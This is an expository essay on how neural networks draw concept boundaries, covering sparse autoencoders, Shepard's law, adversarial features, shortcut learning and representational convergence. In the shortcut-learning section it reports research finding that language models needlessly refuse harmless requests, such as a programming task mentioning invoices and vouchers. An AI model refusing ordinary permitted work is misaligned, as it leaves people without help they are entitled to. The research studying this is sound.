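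Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They proved that it lowers the training loss when one feature occurs only with another, and reproduced it in an artificial example with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, the unit for the more general feature stopped activating in cases where the more specific one was present.

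The researchers also set the "short" feature to zero in the language model, which reduced the model's tendency to give S as the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. Removing everything in the feature except its "starts with S" component had no significant effect. So the model was using the information that "short" starts with S, and the gap was in the researchers' list of features. A simple probe also classified first letters better than any of the features did.

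A person sorting words by first letter would not make an exception for "short". The exception arises only because the list happens to contain a feature for that word. The same could happen to more important concepts. If a list had features for "person" and "nurse", the "person" feature could be active on nearly everyone but zero on nurses. Someone who used it to check whether a robot had noticed a person would get the right answer in almost every test, but would miss nurses. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the list's size or the strength of the penalty did not solve the problem. This is a reason to be cautious about any single feature that researchers link to a model's misbehaviour.

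### Lists that disagree

As a list of features grows, a general feature often splits into narrower ones, such as "mathematics" into "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase l. The two features together still cover the letter, so splitting need not cause trouble, but it leaves unclear which list is right.

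In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a complete list of features with no smaller parts. They trained eight autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with lists of 768 to 98,304 features. When they added features from larger lists to smaller ones, some improved the rebuilt representations, so the smaller list had been missing something, while others made them worse because they duplicated features already in the list.

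Some features in the larger lists also combined more general ones. When Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions themselves, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A list of six features, one for each colour and each shape, describes a blue square with two features. A list of nine, one for each combination, needs only one. The penalty on active features therefore favours the longer list, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

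Both lists describe the blue square correctly, but each leaves something out. The six-feature list doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape when a picture contains several objects. The nine-feature list does, but it has no feature shared by all blue things. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a list size that suits their purpose, much as Hennig does for clusters of data. They remain unsure whether a single correct list exists. Their experiments changed the lists and measured how well the lists rebuilt the network's representations. This method didn't find a single correct list, but the network may still have one.

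### Prototypes in DINOv2

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find 32,000 features in DINOv2, the vision model in which probes could detect whether two patches belong to the same object. The autoencoder describes each patch's 768-number representation with about eight features. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can find different features in each training run, so Fel and colleagues required every feature direction to be a mixture of representations from real images.

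Some of the features have boundaries that don't match any human word. For many classes of object, one of the most important features for classification is active everywhere in the picture except on the object. In a picture of a rabbit on grass, this feature is active on the grass, but only when the rabbit is visible. When Fel and colleagues masked the rabbit, the feature disappeared from the grass too. A researcher who saw only a map of the feature in the original picture might conclude that the classifier relies on the background. The masking shows what the feature depends on, but not what the network would do without the feature.

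Other results fit poorly with the linear hypothesis. Many directions form tight clusters instead of being nearly perpendicular. Some pairs point in opposite directions, such as those for white shirts and black shirts. Three features that encode position are active across the whole dataset. These results describe the autoencoder's list of directions, so they could partly reflect how the autoencoder works.

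Fel and colleagues propose that a patch's representation is a sum of several mixtures of prototypes. One mixture might place the patch near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours and a third near "fluffy" among textures. In symbols,

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} z_i A_i,$$

where the rows of $A_i$ are the prototypes in group $i$, the weights in $z_i$ are never negative and add up to one, and $S$ contains the few groups in use. All possible mixtures of a group's prototypes form a convex shape with prototypes at its corners. A concept is then a corner or a region near it. Fel and colleagues name this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the mathematical term for adding shapes together.

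Their theoretical argument comes from the design of transformers. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each image patch, so its output lies inside the convex shape that those vectors span. The network then adds the outputs of its heads. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the network has a fixed "rabbit" corner that all pictures share. The vectors come from the picture, so the shape's corners change from one picture to the next.

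Ten prototypes per image rebuilt the patches' representations more accurately than the sparse autoencoder did, although the autoencoder has to use one list for all images. Prototypes also tended to occur in groups. Straight lines between two patches' representations soon left the area where real representations lie, while paths through neighbouring patches stayed close to it. If the same holds for whole images, Tětková and colleagues' straight-line test mostly measures how networks treat representations that real images would never produce. Fel and colleagues call these results "compatible evidence, not proof", because other arrangements could produce the same patterns. They also cite work by Park and others from 2025 and 2026, which found that categories in language models can form shapes with flat sides and corners.

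Steering experiments could help to show whether a network represents concepts as directions or as prototypes. Researchers often steer a model by adding a concept's direction to its representations, and several have found that the benefit levels off or reverses if they add too much. Prototypes would explain this, since a representation pushed past the "rabbit" corner leaves the region that the network uses, while a direction with no end point would not explain it. But a large enough push in any direction might disrupt a network, so the test would have to compare pushing along a direction with moving towards a prototype and stopping there. Fel and colleagues propose steering towards a prototype but do not report trying it.

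Even if the hypothesis is right, a layer's representations would not be enough to identify the groups of prototypes that produced them. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of three line segments and also of two triangles, so its shape doesn't show which were added. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at the attention weights and the earlier layers, where the separate shapes may still be visible.

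## Why boundaries decide how learning generalizes

The shape of a concept's boundary inside a network determines how the network treats new items. The psychologist Roger Shepard worked out how this happens for the simplest learner, one that has seen a single example and doesn't know how far the concept extends.

### Shepard's law

In a typical experiment, a person or animal learns a response to one stimulus, such as a tone, and the experimenter measures how often other stimuli produce the same response. Shepard related the results not to physical distance but to distance in a psychological space, like the one that researchers made from similarity ratings of line drawings. In that space, the probability of generalizing to a stimulus at distance $d$ is close to

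$$g(d) = e^{-\mu d}.$$

Each extra unit of distance multiplies the probability by the same factor, and $\mu$ sets how fast it falls.

Shepard's explanation starts from natural kinds. He wrote in 1987, in a passage quoted in *Concept Formation*, that an object that matters for survival is "never sui generis" and always belongs to some class. The class occupies what he called a consequential region of psychological space. An animal that has safely eaten one berry can infer that the berry lies in the region of edible things, but not where that region ends. Shepard and Kannappan's *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* describes the best guess as an average over all the regions that contain the berry.

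In one dimension the calculation is short. Suppose berries differ only in colour, and the edible ones cover an unbroken range of unknown length $s$. A range that contains the first berry can start anywhere within a span of length $s$. A second berry at distance $d$ also falls inside for $s-d$ of that span, or for none of it if the range is shorter than $d$. If $p(s)$ is the probability of each length, then

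$$g(d) = \frac{\int_d^\infty (s-d)\,p(s)\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s\,p(s)\,ds}.$$

If the animal knows only that ranges have an average length of $1/\mu$, the distribution that assumes the least is $p(s) = \mu e^{-\mu s}$. The formula then gives exactly $e^{-\mu d}$. Other reasonable choices give nearly the same curve. With an average range of 10 shades, a berry 10 shades away has a 0.37 chance of being edible, and one 30 shades away has a 0.05 chance.

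The law doesn't determine which things are close together. Shepard assumed that natural selection had shaped psychological space so that natural kinds are not, on average, stretched in any one direction, whereas a network's space comes from its training. Two learners could therefore both obey the law but generalize differently if they place the same berries at different distances.

Old boundaries can also change these distances. Shepard and Kannappan simulated a small network with 20 stimuli in a row, and taught it ten responses one after another, each to the same five stimuli. They then taught it a new response to one of the five. The response spread to neighbouring stimuli as usual, but dropped more sharply at the old boundaries.

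### Three Dalmatians

In 2001 the psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended Shepard's theory to several examples, and to concepts that need not be regions in a space. Their learner has a list of candidate concepts, each with a prior probability. If someone picks examples at random from a concept with $s$ members, each member has a chance of $1/s$ of being picked. The probability of seeing the examples $X$ under a candidate concept $h$ is then

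$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{n}$$

for $n$ examples that all belong to $h$, and zero if any of them doesn't. This is the size principle. Every further example favours the smaller of two concepts that fit, because three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange way to illustrate "animal". To judge a new item $y$, the learner adds up the probabilities of the concepts that contain it:

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \frac{\sum_{h \ni y} P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h} P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}.$$

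Suppose an adult points to three Dalmatians and calls each one a "dax". Learner A has three candidate concepts with equal priors: Dalmatians (5 members), dogs (20) and animals (100). Their likelihoods are $(1/5)^3 = 0.008$, $(1/20)^3 = 0.000125$ and $(1/100)^3 = 0.000001$. A Labrador is a dax only if the word means "dog" or "animal", so the learner gives it a probability of $0.000126/0.008126$, or about 0.0155, of being a dax. A spotted cow is a dax only if the word means "animal", so its probability is about 0.0001.

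Learner B has the concept "spotted things" instead of a concept of Dalmatians, with 10 members and a likelihood of 0.001. For B, the spotted cow is a dax if the word means "spotted thing" or "animal", which has a probability of $0.001001/0.001126$, or about 0.89.

| Dalmatians seen | A: Labrador | A: spotted cow | B: Labrador | B: spotted cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
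| 3 | 0.0155 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 10 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Both learners have seen the same data and apply the same rule without error. More Dalmatians only make them surer of incompatible answers. After three examples, adding "Dalmatian" to B's list would cut its estimate that the cow is a dax from 0.89 to 0.11, with no new data. A single new example would also resolve the disagreement, but the adult would have to know which one to show. If the adult next called a Labrador a dax, that would rule out both "Dalmatian" and "spotted thing", and both learners would put the probability that the cow is a dax at 0.0016.

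The disagreement doesn't depend on the size principle. If the Dalmatians had turned up by chance instead of being picked to illustrate the word, every concept that fits them would be equally likely. A would then give the cow a probability of 1/3 and B 2/3, however many Dalmatians they saw.

*Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* (Poth, 2022) argues that the Bayesian model complements explanations based on similarity rather than replacing them. The example shows that the model needs a complement, because its formula turns a list of concepts into predictions but can't explain why A's list contains "Dalmatian" and B's contains "spotted thing".

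### Patterns that people cannot see

Nobody writes out a network's candidate concepts, which may include some that people could never have listed. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network classified an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although the photograph looked unchanged to people.

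Researchers first took such errors for accidents of training. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of them come from patterns that really do predict the label. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature $f$ be any number that one can compute from an image $x$. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label,

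$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] > 0,$$

and robust if it still does so after the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker could make:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it.

To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. For each photograph, they chose a different class, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained classifier predicted that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. A photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", although any person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these photographs and tested it on normal ones with correct labels.

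In one version they chose the new class at random. In the other, they gave every image in a class the same wrong label, so every dog might be labeled "frog". The table shows accuracy on normal photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and from a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
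| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. With random labels, the altered pictures might have contained a little visible information about the new class. With fixed wrong labels, a network that relied on what people can see would have learned to call dogs frogs, and would have failed on normal dogs. These networks must have learned something else from the altered pictures that was also present in ordinary photographs.

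Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They also showed that some adversarial examples contain no such pattern. They made altered pictures that fooled one network but not others of the same design, and networks trained on these pictures scored only 11.3% and 7.8%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. When Crawford and colleagues slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured the pictures, the fooled network went back to the original label for 86% of them, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. A misclassified panda therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has a concept people lack, since the error may only reflect a weakness in that particular network.

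### Artefacts or kinds

Buckner asks what the predictive patterns are and connects them with Goodman's "grue". Networks seem to detect similarities other than those Quine thought evolution had taught people to notice, and these also support successful predictions. Buckner warns that predictive success doesn't prove they are real features of the world, because they could be artefacts, meaning by-products of how a system processes its input.

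Artefacts can be useful for prediction. A lens flare shows where the light source in a photograph is, though nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. When Buckner lived in Germany, he regularly got a visual migraine while cycling through one forest, caused by sunlight flickering through the trees. The jagged pattern in his vision perfectly predicted that he was cycling there, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

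A pattern that people can't see may still be real. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people. Those contrasts may explain why a mating display succeeds.

Buckner suggests two tests. The first, triangulation, checks whether quite different methods find the same pattern. The second, intervention, checks what else changes when the pattern is changed. Taking migraine medicine changes nothing about the forest, but if changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was real. Neither test settles the question for every purpose, since a film director may want the lens flares.

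Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in effect carried out the first test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They made one version of CIFAR-10 that kept mainly robust features and another that kept mainly non-robust ones. They trained networks on each in four ways: with labels, by matching views of a picture, by filling in hidden patches and by removing noise. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using each network's representations, as a percentage of its performance when the same method was trained on normal pictures. With the method that did worst, the robust version reached 79% and the non-robust version 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

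This is good evidence that the patterns matter less to other learners, but weaker evidence that they are artefacts. Testing the bird's plumage with several kinds of human eye would give the same negative result. Training without labels also did not reward the networks for keeping a faint pattern whose only use was to predict a label.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns that seem meaningless alone but are closely connected to patterns people recognize. It allows that other non-robust features are independent quirks of a dataset.

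*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes instead that at least one cause of adversarial examples is the way the network represents features. If a network's feature directions are only nearly perpendicular, an attacker can activate one feature by slightly changing many that overlap with it. If this were the only cause, the "cat" signal in an altered dog picture would clearly be an artefact. But that would make it hard to explain why a second network trained on such signals can recognize normal cats, unless features overlap in similar ways in both networks.

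### Shortcuts in current models

A network can also draw a boundary in the wrong place by using visible patterns. In shortcut learning, it relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in training but not elsewhere, as the classifiers that recognized animals by their fur did.

Language models do the same with behaviour. After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further on collections of examples, some showing it how to write code, others how to refuse harmful requests or correct false claims. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that such examples show that a behaviour should occur but seldom show the full boundary of when. If the requests in the coding examples are unusually formal, the data fit both "write code when asked for code" and "write code when the request is formal".

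Murray and colleagues tested models from late 2025. When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It had the sum right, so the mistake came from some feature of the question that set off the behaviour of correcting people, not from bad arithmetic. Claude Opus 4.5 responded to a parent who had locked a child in a room as if the message were an amusing riddle, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

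To find such cases, the researchers wrote a program that composes prompts from features such as "is in Russian" or "restricts the answer to yes or no", scores the model's replies, and builds new prompts from the features of those that got the worst replies. For four of the seven models, all 75 final prompts in the search for needless refusals produced one, compared with 1% for Opus 4.5. These figures don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the program was looking for failures. But when the researchers rephrased each prompt in 20 ways and collected 100 replies to each version, failure rates were usually still in the tens of per cent, so the failures didn't depend on the exact wording.

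They could trace causes only in Tülu 3, whose developers have published its training data. Many of its failures matched patterns in that data, such as a broad concept represented by a narrow set of examples. For the commercial models, the link to training data is inferred from similar behaviour.

### Bad predictions and different lines

Shortcuts and invisible patterns both put a network's boundary somewhere people would not. Such a boundary may give wrong answers when conditions change, even by the standard the network was trained on, or it may still predict well.

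In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment with random labels on five sets of medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained only on the invisible patterns reached 59% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. They also trained networks to resist small alterations, which makes them rely more on features people can see. They then tested all the networks on images degraded by blur, noise and other changes.

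| Images | Ordinary training | Trained to resist alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, normal | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, normal | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The invisible patterns seem to help on images like those in training and to hurt on degraded ones. A hospital with unreliable scanners would therefore have reason to avoid them, whether or not they are real signs of disease. But failure on blurred images doesn't show that a pattern is a false sign, because blur can wipe out real signs too. A stricter test would use sharp images from other hospitals, where a real sign of disease should still help the network but a quirk of one hospital's equipment should not. Mouton and colleagues did not have such images, and they used only small images and one type of convolutional network.

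The exception was chest X-rays, where the network trained only on invisible patterns scored 82% at detecting pneumonia (guessing would score 50%) and still did well on degraded images. This is the study's best candidate for a boundary that predicts well but that humans don't draw, although the pattern could be a quirk of how the X-rays were made.

The two kinds of failure also need different corrections. Suppose the three Dalmatians carry a mite that lives on any spotted coat, and the learners have to predict which other animals carry it. Then B is right about the cow, and A can discover its own mistake by examining the cow. If the learners instead have to predict what people call a "dax", and people mean Dalmatians, then B is wrong. Examining the cow won't correct B, because nothing about the cow shows what people call it. B can learn that only from people, and only if the case comes up.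 B would pass a test made up of Dalmatians, Labradors and brown cows, so whoever wrote the test would have to think of including a spotted cow to catch the error.

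## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

The two learners who saw the Dalmatians disagreed about the cow because one had the concept "Dalmatian" and the other had "spotted thing". Such disagreements would be rare if every capable learner ended up with the same concepts. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) proposed that this is roughly what happens.

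According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, most details of a thing make no difference far away from it, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there. A driver approaching a parked lorry needs to know its position and size but not how its molecules are arranged. Under the hypothesis, many kinds of learner will also come to use about the same summaries, which are the concepts people already use. If so, a robot could acquire the concepts "letter" or "dog" just by learning to predict the world, which Wentworth thinks would "dramatically simplify" AI alignment.

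One reader of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that different languages, cultures and academic fields form different abstractions, even though people have nearly identical brains. This counts against a strict version of the hypothesis. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) support the hypothesis in *Natural Latents* by pointing out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Babies could hardly do this unless they had already narrowed down what the word might mean.

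### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell also prove when one learner can count on another to have a matching concept. They treat a concept as a latent, a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose someone tosses a coin 2,000 times, in two batches of 1,000. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the batches and $\Lambda$ the latent. The first condition, mediation, is that once a learner knows $\Lambda$, neither batch helps it to predict the other:

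$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

The other condition, redundancy, is that either batch alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so that at most a small uncertainty $\varepsilon$ remains:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon.$$

A latent that meets both conditions is natural. The coin's bias comes close. If we know the coin lands heads 70% of the time, we learn nothing about the second batch from the first. We could also estimate an unknown bias from either batch, usually to within three percentage points. The batches have to be large, because a single toss would not be enough for an estimate. Other ways of summarizing the tosses fail one condition or the other.

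| Candidate | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Record of every toss in the first batch | yes | no |
| Which side came up more often | no | nearly always |
| The coin's bias | yes | approximately |

The middle candidate fails because it leaves out too much. If a learner knows only that heads were more common, seeing 900 heads in the first batch should still lead it to expect about 900 in the second. But the candidate is easy to recover. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, if every bias is equally likely beforehand, one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the other, compared with one bit for a fair toss. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

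Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about both batches, and each uses a latent that makes the batches independent. By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it can be determined from Bob's. This is because Bob's latent must capture everything the two batches have in common, and that includes Alice's latent, which can be worked out from either batch alone. Bob's latent may also contain much more, such as the full record of the first batch.

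Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either the first batch or the second as his latent, because conditioning on either one trivially makes the batches independent. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either batch alone. If both learners have natural latents, each latent determines the other. These results hold approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

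The theorem makes a strong assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Someone who expects emeralds to be grue and someone who expects them to be green make different predictions about the emeralds of 2040, and the two learners with the Dalmatians made different predictions about the cow, so the theorem doesn't apply to either disagreement. Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe into the same parts, and some parts of the world may have no natural latent between them. Even when the theorem applies, Bob need not represent Alice's concept separately, just as a record of 1,000 coin tosses can be used to estimate the coin's bias without listing the bias itself. Someone would have to find the concept, and researchers' lists of features differ even for a single network.

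### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Whether real networks share concepts is an empirical question. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different tasks and data, including images and text, are converging on one statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. They expect convergence because few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions.

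They also derive what the shared representation would be in an idealized world. Suppose a network learns to judge whether two observations $x_a$ and $x_b$ occurred close together in time. Its representations $f$ then satisfy

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Things that occur together more often than chance would predict get similar representations. A network that learned from pictures and one that learned from sentences would arrive at the same values, provided that every event had exactly one picture and one sentence. Huh and colleagues give a counterexample themselves: the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is easy to write but hard to convey in a picture.

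To test the hypothesis, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture $i$, a vision model picks out the ten most similar pictures, $N_A(i)$. A language model that receives only the captions picks out the ten most similar captions, $N_B(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that match:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}, \qquad k = 10.$$

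Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16, or 1.6 matching neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong or weak agreement. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the items, and these can show convergence where there is none. Networks with longer representations look more alike even if they are unrelated, and deeper networks give researchers more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for both by shuffling the captions among the pictures and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs reached. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation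 between centered kernel alignment, a common measure of overall arrangement, and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that this correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best-matching layers. The trend kept its direction when the paper compared fixed layers instead, so it treats convergence in overall arrangement as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had tried to show one form of this convergence by joining all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. More capable models shared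 more links. But *From Plato to Aristotle* found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the original measure. *What Converges* also gave links less credit when their lengths differed between the two models. The stricter this requirement was, the less agreement grew with the models' ability.

Even agreement about neighbours depends on how many items the collection contains. In a small collection, the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other car, but in a large one, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) expanded the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, and the agreement score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models,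 or of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

Shi and colleagues point out that part of that fall comes from the measure, because the ten nearest of 15 million items are much closer to a given item than the ten nearest of 1,024. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead, the score hardly changed with the size of the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share coarse categories but arrange the members differently. In their data, though, the models also seem to share some of the finer arrangement. Within single classes of photographs, vision and language models' agreement on which pictures were more alike was 77 to 85% as high as the agreement between two vision models.

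Some similarity between networks does not come from learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights scored 0.864 on centered kernel alignment, while trained ones scored 0.612. Critics add that nearly all current networks learn from photographs and text that people made, so networks that agree may have picked up the same human habits. Such agreement would be poor evidence about which concepts an arbitrary learner would form, but it would help the household robot, which needs to match human concepts.

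### How far networks agree with people

Researchers often compare networks with people using an odd-one-out test. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. For a network, researchers find the two pictures with the most similar representations and count the third as its choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that a simple linear transformation of a network's representations made its choices agree much better with people's. The networks apparently had much of the information relevant to people's choices but weighted it differently.

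Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues went further and retrained the networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They first adjusted one vision model to match human choices, including how uncertain people were. They then used this model's choices on many new triplets to train other networks. To test the results, they collected choices from 473 people on three sorts of triplet. The table shows how often each network chose the same picture as most people. Guessing would give 33%.

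| Triplet | Before retraining | After retraining | Individual people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were on broad categories. One network had represented lizards as similar to plants and fruits with matching textures or colours, and retraining moved them closer to other animals. The retrained networks also usually learned new categories better from a single example. So human-like structure helps networks learn, but ordinary training had not produced it.

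This can be reconciled with Koepke and colleagues' finding that models share coarse categories, because a network can place lizards next to other lizards and still place them closer to leaves than to dogs. The neighbour measure tests only whether the lizards are together, while the broad triplets test how distant groups relate to one another. Gröger and colleagues also found agreement on neighbours but not on distances.

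Language models also recover human categories only in part. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s, grouped them by their representations in more than 40 language models, and compared the groups with the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Scale alone doesn't bring models closer to human categories, since BERT-large, with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size.

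The models did worse on typicality. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models the similarity between an item and its category name correlated with these ratings at less than 0.2. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study of Italian, likewise found that models had more trouble picking the more typical of two items when people saw little difference between them.

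Shani and colleagues explain these results by a trade-off between compression and detail. They score a set of categories $C$ for items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the information, in bits, that an item's category gives about which item it is, and it grows as the categories get narrower. The second is how far the items' representations $e_i$ lie, on average, from the centre of their category, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Lower scores are better, and the models' groups always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep detail that helps them reason flexibly.

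However, the comparison favours the models, because the researchers formed the groups with k-means, which minimizes the spread that the second term measures. People formed their categories for other purposes. The result shows that human categories aren't the most compact ones, but it doesn't show that models discard details people keep. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from LLaMA3-70B, a larger language model, matched human categories better than older word representations did, but diverged from people on features that depend on vision.

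### Agreement at the boundary

Two learners can score highly on all of these measures and still draw a boundary in different places. If 50 of 1,000 items are borderline, learners who agree on half of those and on all the others will agree on 97.5% overall. Even learners with identical representations can draw the boundary differently. Two robots could have the same representations, and so get a perfect score on every similarity measure, while one requires stronger evidence than the other before it treats something as a person. Only one of them might then recognize someone curled up under a blanket.

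*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with the disjunction problem in philosophy. If part of a network responds to horses and also to cows at dusk, it may represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "horse or cow at dusk" and always be right. The paper argues that the measures behind the Platonic hypothesis can't settle such questions.

The boundary triplets in Muttenthaler and colleagues' test are weak evidence about things that people find hard to place. Few of them can have included such things, since individual people chose the same picture as the majority 89% of the time. Response times are better evidence. On broad categories, the original networks' uncertainty was almost unrelated to how long people took to choose, with correlations of at most 0.18. After retraining, the correlations were about 0.5, so a network can learn from people which comparisons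 are difficult.

Shani and colleagues' data would allow a more direct test. One of the old experiments recorded how sure people were that each item belonged to its category, including doubtful items such as a Band-Aid in the clothing category. The overall score mixes these with clear cases such as dresses, but researchers could compare models with people on the doubtful items alone.

### From temperature to harm

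Wentworth and Lorell's best physical example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas. A learner can find the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it is known, measuring one portion gives almost no further information about distant ones. Many physical kinds may work similarly, since a learner can discover much of what there is to know about seals by studying half a dozen of them.

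Value-laden concepts meet the redundancy condition less often. The resident's attachment to her brother's letter might qualify, because what she does with the letter this year and what she says about it next year could each reveal that attachment. But she has never mentioned the bus ticket from 1974, so most of what the robot observes contains no sign that the ticket is a keepsake. A robot could predict nearly everything in the house correctly without using that fact.

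Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis are less sure that it covers human values than that it covers the things people care about, such as dogs and other people. The experiments provide little evidence about either. Language models do agree with one another about some concepts related to conduct. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compared how three models relate 1,036 concepts to one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement was above 0.994 for "active listening" and "setting boundaries", but only 0.868 for "exact closed-form solution". The study did not compare the models with people, and models that learn from similar text would be expected to agree.

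Language and vision models may find it harder to agree on abstract concepts. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) tested models on analogies, such as "car" is to "cars" as another noun is to its plural. Text models had the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time and vision models less than 45% of the time, probably because pictures convey abstract concepts poorly. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more optimistic about a shared structure but leaves open whether "freedom" and "justice" align as well as "dog" and "chair".

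Disagreement among people also limits how far learners will arrive at the same concepts. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) notes that even trained annotators systematically disagree about what counts as hate speech. If two groups of annotators draw different lines, a learner can't recover one group's line from the other group's labels. It could still learn what the groups have in common, and each group's line separately. But where the groups differ, a better model of the world would not settle which line to apply.

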